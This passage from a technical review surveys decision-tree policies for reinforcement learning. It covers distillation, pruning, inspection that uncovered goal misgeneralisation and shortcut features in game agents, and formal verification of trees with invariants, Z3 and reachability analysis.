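|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| CartPole, pole starts hanging down | 444 | 414 | 599 | 517 |
| Pendulum, two actions | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
| Crossing a 3D grid with hazards | 0 | 49.3 | 0 | 53.2 |
| Tiger hunting an antelope | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Crossing a 12 × 12 frozen lake | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
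| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

VIPER usually does well when its teacher does well and badly when its teacher does badly. DQN never learned to cross the 3D grid, so VIPER had no successful policy to copy, while DTPO got most of the way to PPO's return. On the frozen lake, PPO and DTPO both did badly and VIPER did well. A team that wants a small tree should therefore try both approaches, since doing so takes only extra computing time.

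The number of leaves needed for a near-optimal return also varies with the task. Vos and Verwer found that 4 leaves were enough for CartPole and 16 for Pendulum. In the version of CartPole where the pole starts hanging down and the agent has to swing it up first, the tree needed between 64 and 128 leaves. A person can read parts of a tree that size, but probably can't remember all of it at once.

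### When the whole problem is known

A finite Markov decision process is a complete model of a system, with finitely many states and known probabilities for every transition. When engineers have such a model, a solver can in principle find the best tree of a given size and prove that no better one exists. Vos and Verwer published one such method, OMDT, in 2023. According to Kinská and colleagues, OMDT doesn't scale beyond depth 3, and a newer exact tool, dtPaynt, ran out of time on most of their test problems.

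Building the tree can also be treated as a reinforcement learning problem, called an iterative bounding Markov decision process. At first, the agent has only bounds on the tank's level, 0 and 1. It can test, for a small penalty each time, whether the level is above 0.5 and, if so, whether it is above 0.75. After enough tests, it takes a real action and the bounds reset. If the agent always makes the same choice given the same bounds, its tests and actions form a tree. The penalty per test keeps the tree small.

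The agent has to act on the bounds alone, without seeing the state or remembering earlier steps, and reinforcement learning handles such problems badly. In *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) tested the approach on classification tasks with only 16 data points, each of which a tree of depth 2 can solve perfectly. None of their deep reinforcement learning agents found the best tree consistently, mainly because the agents used neural networks to approximate the policy and its values. The researchers found an efficient alternative, but only for classification. They didn't test control tasks, so the approach might still succeed there, but control adds the difficulty that each action affects later states.

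#### Giving up a little optimality

Kinská and colleagues' tool, dtControl 2+ε, produces a tree whose value, such as the probability of reaching a goal safely, is guaranteed to be within a chosen distance ε of the optimum. The tree isn't necessarily the smallest possible. With ε = 0.001, the hillside robot's tree shrank from 33 nodes to five.

The tool first computes the optimal value with Storm and lists good actions for each state. A controller can choose an optimal action in every state and still never reach an exit. Suppose two rooms are side by side, with an exit on the left of the left room and another on the right of the right room. Every move is optimal in the sense that the agent can still get out afterwards, but a controller that goes right in the left room and left in the right room walks back and forth forever. The tool therefore favours actions that also make progress. In this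 example, a tree with a single leaf, "go right", is enough.

Next, the tool removes states in which the choice hardly matters, such as those that the controller never reaches or where even the worst behaviour would lower the probability of success by less than ε. It fits a tree to the remaining states with a greedy algorithm similar to CART and prunes it. Finally, it calculates the tree's exact value. If the tree falls short of the guarantee, the tool simplifies less aggressively and tries again.

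The trees were at most half the size of the strongest competitor's on 23 of 38 test problems, and at most a tenth the size on 10 of those 23. Most of the 38 problems had between 40,000 and 500,000 states. With ε = 0.01, nearly half of the problems needed only one node, because a single fixed action was good enough. This is partly due to the choice of test problems, some of which evidently required little control.

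When failures are serious, an engineer should choose ε based on the acceptable failure rate. If the best controller fails once in 1,000 attempts, a tree within ε = 0.01 of it may fail 11 times in 1,000 and still meet the guarantee. The method also requires the full model, which is rarely available for a patient or a market.

### How much return do larger trees lose?

Ringer and Tokic copied ten publicly available neural policies into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. These trees are too large to read in full, but they show how much performance is lost even before the tree is made small enough to read. The table gives average returns, along with the task sizes listed by Kohler and colleagues.

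| Task | State variables | Actions | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | 3 choices | −101 | −102 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 2 | 1 continuous | 94 | 94 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 1 continuous | −174 | −207 |
| CartPole | 4 | 2 choices | 500 | 488 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 3 choices | −84 | −86 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 4 choices | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLander, continuous | 8 | 2 continuous | 262 | 236 |
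| Swimmer (simulated robot) | 8 | 2 continuous | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | 17 | 6 continuous | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (simulated robot) | 17 | 6 continuous | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On the first eight tasks, the tree's return is close to the network's or higher. On the two robots with six actions, the tree gets 56 and 46 per cent of the network's return. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on the number of leaves is probably the cause. They also suggest that the tree beat the network on LunarLander because the network was overfitted and the simpler tree generalised better. Marton and colleagues trained another network for the same task that scored 241, so the network that the tree copied and beat was weak by comparison.

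Percentages of this kind can also make distillation look almost lossless when the teacher is mediocre. Bastani and colleagues reported a HalfCheetah tree with 9,757 nodes that earned 4,014, or 96 per cent of their network's 4,189. Ringer and Tokic's tree earned more with about a fifth as many nodes, but its percentage is much lower because its teacher earned twice as much. The two teams may have used different versions of the simulator, so the absolute numbers are only roughly comparable.

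### Pruning a tree and keeping a record

Ringer and Tokic then shrink their trees step by step, assuming that rarely used branches are less important. Their method runs the policy, counts visits to each node, removes a batch of the least visited nodes and measures the return again. If the return drops too far, the method splits the batch in half and tries each half separately, until it has found the nodes the policy needs. It also merges neighbouring leaves with the same action, which never changes the policy's behaviour.

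A tolerance limits how much return each edit may lose, and an absolute floor limits how low the return may fall overall. Suppose the original tree has a return of 500, the tolerance is 10 and the floor is 450. The first edit must then leave a return of at least 490. If it leaves 492, the next edit must leave at least 482, so losses can add up over several edits until the return reaches 450. If an edit instead raises the return to 510, the next one still only has to leave at least 490.

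The record lists every accepted edit with the size and measured return of the resulting tree, so a reviewer can see which branches were removed at each step and how much return was lost. The following extract is from the continuous version of LunarLander.

| Leaves | Return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
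| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 116, either because pruning removed harmful branches or because the measurements are noisy. The reported spread is between about 90 and 165 points, so noise could explain much of the pattern. If so, the method will sometimes accept a harmful edit because it happened to test well, and the best tree in the record will look better than it is. Testing the chosen tree again on new episodes would address this. Even so, a return of around 200 from 32 leaves suggests that small trees can do better than the −57 SYMPOL got on the discrete version with a tree of similar size.

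A more serious problem for high-stakes uses is that rarely visited branches may be the ones that handle emergencies. If the tank's level never passed 0.95 during the test runs, the branch for that case would have no visits. Removing it would not change the measured return, so the method would accept the edit. VIPER gives extra weight to critical states, and this kind of pruning could undo the benefit. Ringer and Tokic measure the return after each edit because some rarely visited nodes are crucial, but this protects only against failures that occur in the tests. A reviewer can at least see from their record that the branch is gone. Kinská and colleagues' pruning step calculates each candidate tree's exact value from the model, so rare events count in proportion to their probability even if no simulation would have produced them.

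### Is there a trade-off between readability and return?

Rudin claims that readable models need not be less accurate. Kohler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning, that making a policy more interpretable "does not necessarily reduce performances" and can even increase them. They distilled networks into roughly 40,000 simpler policies, which were trees, oblique trees, linear formulas and very small networks. About 35,000 were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games.

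The copies almost always matched the original network on the simple control tasks, but on average they fell short of it on the robots and the Atari games. Small networks tended to do best on simple control, and trees on Atari. A small network offered the best balance between simplicity and return on LunarLander, and a tree did on Pong. None of the copies solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 state variables.

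The claim is well supported for some tasks, but it cannot hold in general, because a sufficiently large network could represent or closely imitate the best tree with 16 leaves. Restricting the search to small trees can never raise the best achievable return. When a tree beats a network, as on LunarLander or in the lava puzzle, the network's training must have failed to find the best policy. The tree is then the better choice, though better training of the network could reverse the result.

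The claim also depends on what counts as success. Kohler and colleagues treat HalfCheetah as solved at a return of 3,000. Ringer and Tokic's tree comfortably meets that standard, although its return is 44 per cent lower than its teacher's. In a factory, that difference could be worth a lot of money. In other applications, any return above the threshold may be equally good, in which case a readable policy that reaches it loses no useful performance.

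#### Many joints and continuous actions

A leaf normally holds one fixed action, so a tree can only approximate a smoothly changing action in steps. If the ideal force on a joint rises steadily from −1 to 1 as one variable increases, and an error of up to 0.1 is acceptable, ten leaves are enough. If a second joint depends on another variable in the same way, a single tree has to divide both variables and needs 10 × 10 = 100 leaves. Six such joints would require a million. Real robots need fewer, because their joints move together and visit only a small part of the state space, but the example explains why trees fall behind on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which have six joints to control, and not on Swimmer, which also has continuous actions but only two joints.

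Using a separate tree for each joint would require only 6 × 10 = 60 leaves in total in this example, but a reader would have to work out how the six trees interact. Putting formulas in the leaves would also help, though it would make the policy harder to read, as described earlier. For some robots it may be better not to use trees, since Kohler and colleagues point to earlier work in which plain linear formulas solved tasks of this type.

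#### Raw images

None of these experiments tests a tree on raw images. Bastani and colleagues gave their Pong tree the positions and velocities of the ball and paddle, Kohler and colleagues used versions of Atari games that list the objects on the screen, and Vos and Verwer chose tasks with informative variables because an image's variables are single pixels. Trees would probably do badly on images. A greyscale picture of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 variables, and the result of a test such as "pixel 3,412 is brighter than 0.5" can change when the ball moves slightly. Even if such a tree performed well, a reader could not make sense of its rules.

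When the input is an image, the usual approach is to have another program find the objects first and pass their positions to the tree. That program is often a neural network, which may miss an object or report the wrong position. The tree's rules are still readable, but the accuracy of their inputs then depends on a network that nobody can read. This matters less in a chemical plant, where sensors already report temperatures and pressures as numbers, than in a task that depends on a camera or a medical scan.

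## What does reading the whole policy reveal?

Reading a small tree in full can show that an agent solves its training task with a rule that will fail elsewhere. In the clearest case, a tree showed that a Pong agent was following its opponent's paddle instead of the ball. In the other cases below, the researchers either had reason to expect the fault or could have seen it by watching the agent play. Reading a tree can't reveal a fault in the program that computes the tree's input variables.

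### What an inspector looks for

An inspector can start by listing the variables that the task requires and checking that the tree tests them. A tank controller that never tests the inflow can't react to a storm until the level has risen. The inspector can also look for variables that should make no difference. If the tank's tree tested the day of the week, it would probably have picked up a coincidence in the training data. Marton and colleagues show a milder example in a CartPole tree with 59 nodes. The upper tests mostly concern the pole's angle and angular velocity, but many of the lower ones concern the cart's position, which they say a perfect score doesn't require.

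Thresholds can be implausible too. The tank's inflow never exceeds 0.2, so the test "q is above 0.25" always fails and the branch behind it is never reached. An earlier test can also make a later one redundant, since a level above 0.7 is always above 0.6. Marton and colleagues automatically remove both kinds of unreachable branch without changing the policy's behaviour. But someone should check an out-of-range threshold before the software deletes it, because the inflow may have been recorded in the wrong units, or its real range may be wider than the designers assumed.

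The tree alone doesn't show which branches the agent used in training, so the inspector also needs a count of visits to each leaf. If no training state reached a leaf, no reward shaped its action, which may be arbitrary. Even a frequently visited leaf can cover mostly untested states. For example, if a leaf prescribes one action for tank levels from 0.7 to 1, but the level never rose above 0.8 in training, that action is untested in two thirds of the range.

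Reading a tree can also confirm that its policy makes sense. In MountainCar, where a car must rock its way out of a valley, Marton and colleagues' tree accelerates the car in the direction it is already moving and mostly uses the car's position to decide how hard to push. This works for the same reason that pushing a swing in the direction it is moving makes it go higher.

### A tree that ignored the goal

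Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. Marton and colleagues looked for it in DistShift, a grid world where the agent must avoid lava and reach a goal square. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Each test in their decision tree checks whether a particular object, such as a wall or lava, is in a particular square of the 3 × 3 block the agent sees.

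The tree solved the training layout consistently. Reading it showed that the agent had learned only to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall. It had not learned how to get around lava or to walk towards the goal. Following the wall was enough because in this layout the wall led to the goal.

They then moved the goal and the lava to random positions, and the agent got stuck. Neural policies failed in the same way, but nobody could have predicted this from their weights. After the researchers retrained the tree on varied layouts, a technique called domain randomisation, it avoided walls and lava, recognised the goal and walked into it, and solved the randomised layouts. They illustrate these results with paths through example layouts and give no success rates. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*,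 describes the same experiment, so his thesis isn't independent confirmation.

#### Varied training can still teach the wrong goal

Domain randomisation doesn't guarantee a fix. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese.

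Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and going to the corner is a mistake in only a share α of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α. Training rarely finds a perfect policy. If it accepts any policy within ε of the best average return, and α ≤ ε, it may accept this mouse's policy. Now suppose that after training the cheese is elsewhere in a share β of the mazes, and going to the corner reduces the return by more than C in each of them. The mouse's average loss is then more than βC. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the mouse loses an average of at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.45 afterwards.

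Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the training mazes. It looks for mazes with high regret, the gap between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to look for it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret loses at most ε after training, wherever the cheese is. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than domain randomisation but still sometimes produced the wrong goal.

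This remedy also works for neural policies, without anyone having to read them. But it requires a simulator that can generate the revealing mazes and a reward that is correct in them. With a tree, the designer can read the retrained policy and check that it now contains a rule about the goal.

### Following the wrong paddle

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built game-playing agents that first list the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size. The agents then calculate relations between objects, such as vertical distance, and choose an action based on these values. The researchers trained a small neural network to make this choice and used VIPER to turn it into a decision tree. In their experiments, software read the objects directly from the game's memory, so the agents didn't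 have to recognise them in an image.

In Pong, the tree's decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. This seemed odd, so the researchers examined the opponent, which is programmed to follow the ball with a small delay. While a random agent played for 100,000 frames, they recorded the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames and found a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

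To check this reading, they made one version of the game in which the opponent keeps playing but is invisible, and another in which it stops moving once it has returned the ball. With the opponent invisible, their agents did no better than random play, and neither did ordinary networks trained on images. Hiding an object is a harsh test, however, because it gives the agent an input it never saw in training. The version where the opponent stops is fairer, since every object stays visible and only the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball is broken.

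Saliency maps of the image-based networks had looked normal. They highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would expect from an agent that tries to hit the ball past its opponent. They showed that the opponent's paddle mattered, but not that the networks used it to locate the ball.

To correct the fault, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. The table gives the average scores for Pong and two other games in which they made corrections.

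| Game | Network trained on images | Object-based agent | Object-based agent, corrected | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −17,098 | −4,336 |

The Pong scores in the table come from the normal game, where the correction did not lower the score. The corrected agent could also play well when the opponent was invisible. But an agent that never sees its opponent can't learn to aim away from it, so the correction might lower the score against a cleverer opponent.

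### When the reward is at fault

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points in total, so the agents tended to stay there and punch. They were pursuing what the reward encouraged, so this isn't goal misgeneralisation. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the joey, and the corrected agent completed the level.

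A correction can introduce a new fault. In Skiing, the game gives the reward for passing between pairs of flags only at the end of the run, so an agent has trouble learning which of its moves earned the points. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the skier's distance to the next two flags, and the agent responded by stopping between them. The researchers then added a reward for speed, which produced the much better score in the table.

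Reading a tree can show what a badly designed reward has taught an agent, but watching the agent play is often enough. In Kangaroo, for example, anyone who watched a game would see that the mother never climbs.

### Editing a tree by hand

Delfosse and colleagues had to retrain their agents to correct them. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues edited the policy instead. Their method, INTERPRETER, distils a neural policy into a tree and converts the tree into a short Python program. Each test in the program uses one variable or the difference between two, such as the horizontal distance between two objects. The program chooses the actions, so changing a line changes the agent's behaviour immediately.

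In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine. According to the manual, the aim is to rescue divers, but the game gives points for killing enemies and none for collecting a diver. Both the network and the tree therefore failed to bring collected divers back to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one rule at the top of a 32-node program to make the submarine go up whenever it has a diver. The agent then saved at least one diver in 98.5 per cent of cases, up from 18.6 per cent.

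Like the change to the tank's threshold, this edit changes the action only in known states, here those where the submarine has a diver. But the submarine now spends more time near the surface, so it may reach states that the old policy rarely visited, where the old rules may work poorly. The new rule also comes before all the others, so the submarine goes up even when an enemy is directly above it. Anyone who edits a tree still has to retest the whole policy.

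Their Pong program used the opponent's vertical position in one of its six tests. They replaced it with the ball's vertical position and changed nothing else. The edited program did as well as before in the normal game and no longer got worse when the opponent rested. The old threshold still made sense because the two positions are almost equal in normal play. Replacing a variable with one on a different scale would also require a new threshold.

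In the game Tennis, no single tree of up to 64 nodes could match the network, which has to play differently on the two sides of the net. So they extracted one 32-node tree for each side and combined them by hand, adding a test that chooses between them based on whether the player is above or below the opponent on the screen. The combination did better than a single tree of 32 or 64 nodes.

### Would a test have found these faults as cheaply?

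Marton and colleagues argue that without a readable policy, finding the fault in DistShift would have required other tools or complex test cases. Yet to confirm the fault, they only had to move the goal and the lava. DistShift's designers also built it to test for this kind of failure, so Marton and colleagues had good reason to expect one. Delfosse and colleagues mention an earlier case in which researchers found a similar fault without reading any policy. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agents ignored it and ran to the end.

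Pong is better evidence for inspection, because there researchers read the tree before they ran the test. Researchers had been training agents on the game for about ten years, and Delfosse and colleagues describe the fault as previously unknown. A test would have been just as easy, since the game has only three moving objects and hiding each in turn takes three experiments. Apparently nobody had thought of hiding the opponent, or had a reason to, before reading the tree.

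Reading the policy helps more as the number of possible experiments grows. Seaquest has 54 variables even after INTERPRETER discards those that never change. Checking each variable separately takes 54 experiments, and checking every pair takes 1,431. A tree with 16 leaves has only 15 tests, so a tester can see which variables the policy uses and at which values its action can change, and concentrate on those. Reading doesn't reveal every fault, since a dangerous sequence of actions can arise from rules that each look sensible. In Bastani and colleagues' toy version of Pong, for instance, a solver found the fault.

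None of these studies measures how often inspection catches faults. The researchers read their own trees and reported the faults they found, and Kohler and colleagues already knew about the Pong and Seaquest faults from the earlier work. Their user study collected ratings but did not count the faults participants detected. A blinded test would give reviewers an unlabeled mix of sound trees and trees with planted faults, and give other reviewers the same amount of time with a simulator. The comparison should count false alarms as well as faults found, because features that look suspicious may be harmless, such as the CartPole tree's checks on the cart's position.

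### Faults behind the variable names

An inspector also needs variables that have a clear meaning. Kohler and colleagues used INTERPRETER to copy a human rule for fertilising maize in a simulator, which applies fixed amounts of fertiliser 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The program chose the same action as the human rule every time, but its first test is whether the nitrogen value minus the number of days since sowing is below −17.5. Subtracting days from nitrogen has no physical meaning. An agricultural expert confirmed that the program relied on sensible variables, but it could prescribe a different amount on the same day if the nitrogen value were different, which the human rule would not do.

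A variable may also be missing from the tree because the agent never received it. In Seaquest, the submarine can run out of oxygen. Kohler and colleagues point out that the agent can't learn to act on the oxygen level if the list of inputs leaves it out. The inspector would notice that the tree never tests for oxygen but would need the list of inputs to find out why. More training can help only if the agent receives the variable.

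When Delfosse and colleagues removed calculated relations, such as distances, from the inputs, the trees got worse in six of nine games, while the neural versions got noticeably worse in only one. A network can work out distances itself, but an axis-aligned tree needs many tests to approximate them. Someone therefore has to choose useful relations in advance, and a poor choice can make the tree both worse and harder to read.

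The most troublesome case is a correctly named variable with the wrong value. Suppose a neural network finds the ball in Pong and passes its position to the tree. Because the ball flickers and the opponent follows it closely, the network could learn to estimate the ball's position from the opponent's paddle. An inspector would see a sensible rule about the ball and approve the tree, because the shortcut would be in the network that supplies the inputs rather than in the tree, where people could see it. The agent would still fail as soon as the opponent stopped moving.

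Delfosse and colleagues partly tested how much poor inputs matter by making the object detector miss 5 per cent of the objects and adding random errors to the positions, with a standard deviation of three pixels. Agents trained with these inputs did about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. However, these agents chose their actions with neural networks rather than trees, and random errors are easier to cope with than a systematic one like the hidden shortcut. To find such a shortcut, an engineer would have to test the object detector separately, for example by comparing its ball positions with those in the game's memory while the opponent stands still.

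## What can be proved about a tree that is hard to prove about a neural network?

An engineer can prove with three short sums that the tree controlling the tank will never let the tank overflow. The same proof for a network with 4,547 weights requires specialised software. Researchers have proved in a similar way that one larger tree never loses a simple version of Pong and that another always gets a car out of a valley. But these are small tasks with known rules, and proofs get much harder as the number of steps grows. Software for verifying networks has also improved, so the advantage of trees may be smaller than early comparisons suggested.

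### Proving that the tank never overflows

The tank's next level is h + q minus the amount drained, or 0 if that is negative. The tank overflows if its level exceeds 1. Each leaf drains a fixed amount, so the next level is highest when both h and q are as high as the leaf's region allows.

| Leaf region | Highest level | Highest inflow | Drain | Highest next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h above 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
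| h up to 0.7, q above 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| h up to 0.7, q up to 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Every state lies in one of these regions, so a tank that starts a step at level 1 or below also ends it there. The same argument applies to every later step, so the tank never overflows. A property that carries over from each step to the next is called an inductive invariant, and it lets us prove something about any number of steps by checking only one.

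Suppose someone mistypes the first leaf's drain as 0.1. The highest next level in that leaf becomes 1.1, at h = 1 and q = 0.2. This state is a counterexample, and the tank can reach it. With a constant inflow of 0.2, the level rises from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9, 1 and then 1.1.

Like a shield, a proof covers only the danger that someone specified. A tree with the single leaf "drain 0.2" also passes the overflow check, although it would often empty the tank. To rule that out, the engineer can add a second property, that a level of at least 0.5 never falls below 0.5. The original tree has this property because its first leaf removes at most 0.2 from a level above 0.7, its second drains less than flows in, and its third drains nothing. The single-leaf tree fails because, with no inflow, it lowers the level from 0.5 to 0.3.

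### How wrong can the readings be?

Sensors are never exact, so an engineer may also want to know how wrong the readings can be before the controller changes its action. The robustness radius of a state is the largest ε such that the policy takes the same action in every state whose variables each differ from the original by at most ε.

At level h = 0.6 and inflow q = 0.05, the valve stays shut. The leaf "drain 0.2" is 0.1 away because it starts at a level of 0.7, and the leaf "drain 0.1" is 0.05 away because it starts at an inflow of 0.1. The radius is the distance to the nearest leaf with a different action, which here is 0.05. If reaching a leaf requires changing several variables, its distance is the largest of those changes. From h = 0.8 and q = 0.05, reaching "drain 0.1" requires the level to fall by 0.1 and the inflow to rise by 0.05, so that leaf is 0.1 away.

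A tree with a small radius can still be safe. The tank wouldn't overflow even if its level sensor read 0.2 too low. At worst, the sensor would show 0.7 when the level is 0.9, and one of the two lower leaves would then bring the level to at most 1. A tree with the single leaf "drain nothing" has a large radius because it never changes its action, but it floods the tank. The radius also depends on the units. An error of 0.05 is a twentieth of the level's range but a quarter of the inflow's.

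Robustness can be useful because computing it doesn't require a model of the environment. Bastani and colleagues measured it for their Pong tree because they had no exact description of how the Atari game works. The tree has 769 nodes, 385 of them leaves. At a given state, they took each leaf whose action differs from the one the tree chooses there, and solved a small optimisation problem to find how far that leaf is from the state. The smallest of these distances is the robustness radius. They did this for five random states. Each took just under 2.9 seconds, and the radii ranged from 0.5 to 2.8.

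They also trained a neural network on the same seven inputs and analysed it with Reluplex, a leading verification tool at the time. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. It located the radius only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree. Larger trees do take longer to verify, and the 7,967-node tree they trained without VIPER's weighting took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

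### A solver finds a losing state

To prove that a player never loses, Bastani and colleagues built a toy version of Pong whose rules they knew exactly. A wall replaces the opponent, and the field is 30 units wide and 20 high. The player moves a paddle 8 units wide along the bottom and loses if the ball gets past it. They trained a network to play and distilled it into a tree with 31 nodes. The network and the tree both achieved the maximum score in all 50 test games.

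The proof uses an invariant, as in the tank example. If a ball that starts in the upper half of the field always returns there, the player never loses. The ball moves up or down by at least one unit per step, so a trip to the bottom and back takes at most 40 steps. The tree's action is fixed within each leaf region, and the ball moves in a straight line between bounces, so the researchers could describe each step as a list of cases, each with a linear formula.

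They then gave Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, the claim that some ball starts in the upper half and doesn't return within 40 steps. Z3 either finds numbers that make such a claim true or proves that none exist. In this case it found some. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it.

The researchers found two repairs for this counterexample. The tree was taking a clearly bad action in one region of the state space, so one repair was to add a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action there. The other was to widen the paddle from 8 units to 9. For each repair, Z3 proved in less than five seconds that no losing state remained.

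The original network didn't lose from the state that Z3 found, so distillation had added a fault, which fifty perfect games had not revealed. The network may have had other faults, and Bastani and colleagues note that they had no way of knowing. A proof about the tree therefore doesn't apply to the network it was copied from.

#### Two weaker proofs for CartPole

Bastani and colleagues had no invariant for CartPole. They extracted a tree with one test and two actions that keeps the pole up while the cart moves to the right. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays within the allowed angle, but only for the first ten steps of a 200-step test episode. The proof covers every start in which the four state variables are within 0.05 of zero. It uses a linear approximation of the equations of motion, which is accurate while the pole is nearly upright.

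They also tried to prove stability, which means that the cart and pole eventually come to rest at the goal. Neither the network nor the first tree was stable. Both still had perfect scores, because the reward required only that the pole not fall. They therefore trained another tree to imitate a classical controller that is known to be stable near the goal. This tree has one test and a linear formula in each of its two leaves.

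The usual way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere and always decreasing. If one exists, the system must settle at the goal. The researchers found one in 3.9 seconds, and it covers all states in which every variable is within 0.03 of the goal. A method that checks the states piece by piece ran for more than ten minutes and covered a region 10¹⁵ times smaller. But the proof concerns only the leaf that contains the goal, so it is a proof about one linear formula. It again relies on an approximation of the motion, though a more accurate one.

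### Following every possible state

Reachability analysis computes all the states a system can reach. Suppose the tank starts at a level between 0 and 0.5. In the first step, the worst cases are an inflow of 0.1 with the valve shut and an inflow of 0.2 with a drain of 0.1, and both raise the level by 0.1. The highest possible level is therefore 0.6 after one step, 0.7 after two and 0.8 after three. In the fourth step, levels above 0.7 fall under the first leaf, which drains at least as much as flows in, so the highest possible level stays at 0.8. The range of levels then stops growing, so the level never exceeds 0.8.

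This result is stronger than the earlier proof because it takes the starting level into account. Suppose someone adds a faulty rule to the tree that drains only 0.1 at levels above 0.95. The one-step check would report an overflow at h = 1, but reachability analysis would show that a tank that starts at 0.5 or below never reaches the levels where the rule applies.

*VESPA* applies this method to trees with more variables:

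1. Start with a box that contains all the starting states.
2. Cut the box along the tree's thresholds, so that each piece has a single action.
3. For each piece, compute a box that contains every state it can lead to in one step.
4. Drop any box that lies inside another with the same action.
5. Check whether any box extends beyond the safe region. If none does, repeat from step 2.

The cuts are exact because the leaf regions are boxes too, but the movement in step 3 is often inexact. Suppose a car's position and velocity both lie between 0 and 1, and its next position is the sum of the two. The next position can be anything from 0 to 2, so the new box includes a car at position 2 with velocity 0, even though a car with velocity 0 cannot have moved beyond 1. The boxes can therefore be too large but never too small. If they all stay within the safe region, the policy is proved safe. If one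 leaves it, the policy may still be safe.

VESPA can also use zonotopes, shapes such as slanted parallelograms, which preserve the relation between position and velocity and follow linear motion exactly. But when a threshold cuts through a zonotope, the pieces are usually no longer zonotopes, so the software has to enclose each piece in a slightly larger zonotope. The researchers used boxes for CartPole, where the tree changes its action often, and zonotopes for MountainCar, where position and velocity are closely linked.

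The number of boxes can grow very quickly. A tree of depth 7 has up to 128 leaves, so it could cut a box into as many as 128 pieces at every step. Even if each box split into only two, there would be more than a billion after 30 steps. Dropping redundant boxes helps, but memory still limits how far the analysis can go. The number of boxes also grows with the number of variables. Dividing each variable into ten intervals gives 10,000 boxes for CartPole's four variables and 10¹⁷ for HalfCheetah's 17.

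#### A high score is not a proof

VESPA was tested on six CartPole trees, three from VIPER and three from SYMPOL, with average returns of at least 490 out of 500. It verified all six for the first ten steps, which agrees with the 2018 proof. It could not verify any of them for 200 steps, and it verified one for only 27.

For some of these trees, the analysis may have run out of memory or raised a false alarm. For two of the VIPER trees, however, the researchers found actual episodes that failed before step 200. One of them failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a one in 8,000 chance of finding a failure. Failures this rare barely change the average return, even though CartPole's reward penalises every one of them.

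Whether such a failure matters depends on the application. Twelve failures in 100 million may be acceptable for a warehouse robot. Such a proof doesn't distinguish between a policy that fails this rarely and one that fails every day, so an engineer who can accept some risk also needs an estimate of the failure rate.

#### Retraining on counterexamples

When VESPA finds a box outside the safe region, it traces the box back through the actions that led to it. For CartPole, it goes back ten steps, to a point where a different action might still have kept the pole up. It then retrains the tree, starting half the episodes from such states and the rest from ordinary ones, and verifies the new tree. A retrained CartPole tree replaces the old one only if VESPA can verify it for at least as many steps as the old one.

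For MountainCar, the property is that the car reaches the top of the hill within 200 steps from every starting position. VESPA divides the starting positions into 16,384 short intervals and checks each one separately. To measure how much the counterexamples contribute, the researchers also ran the procedure with only ordinary starting states.

| | CartPole: average verified steps | CartPole: average return | MountainCar: runs with a full proof | MountainCar: average return |
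|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 63.8 | 496 | 0 of 60 | 84 |
| Retrained from ordinary starts | at least 85.2 | 477 | 46 of 60 | 92 |
| Retrained with counterexamples | at least 92.7 | 423 | 53 of 60 | 92 |

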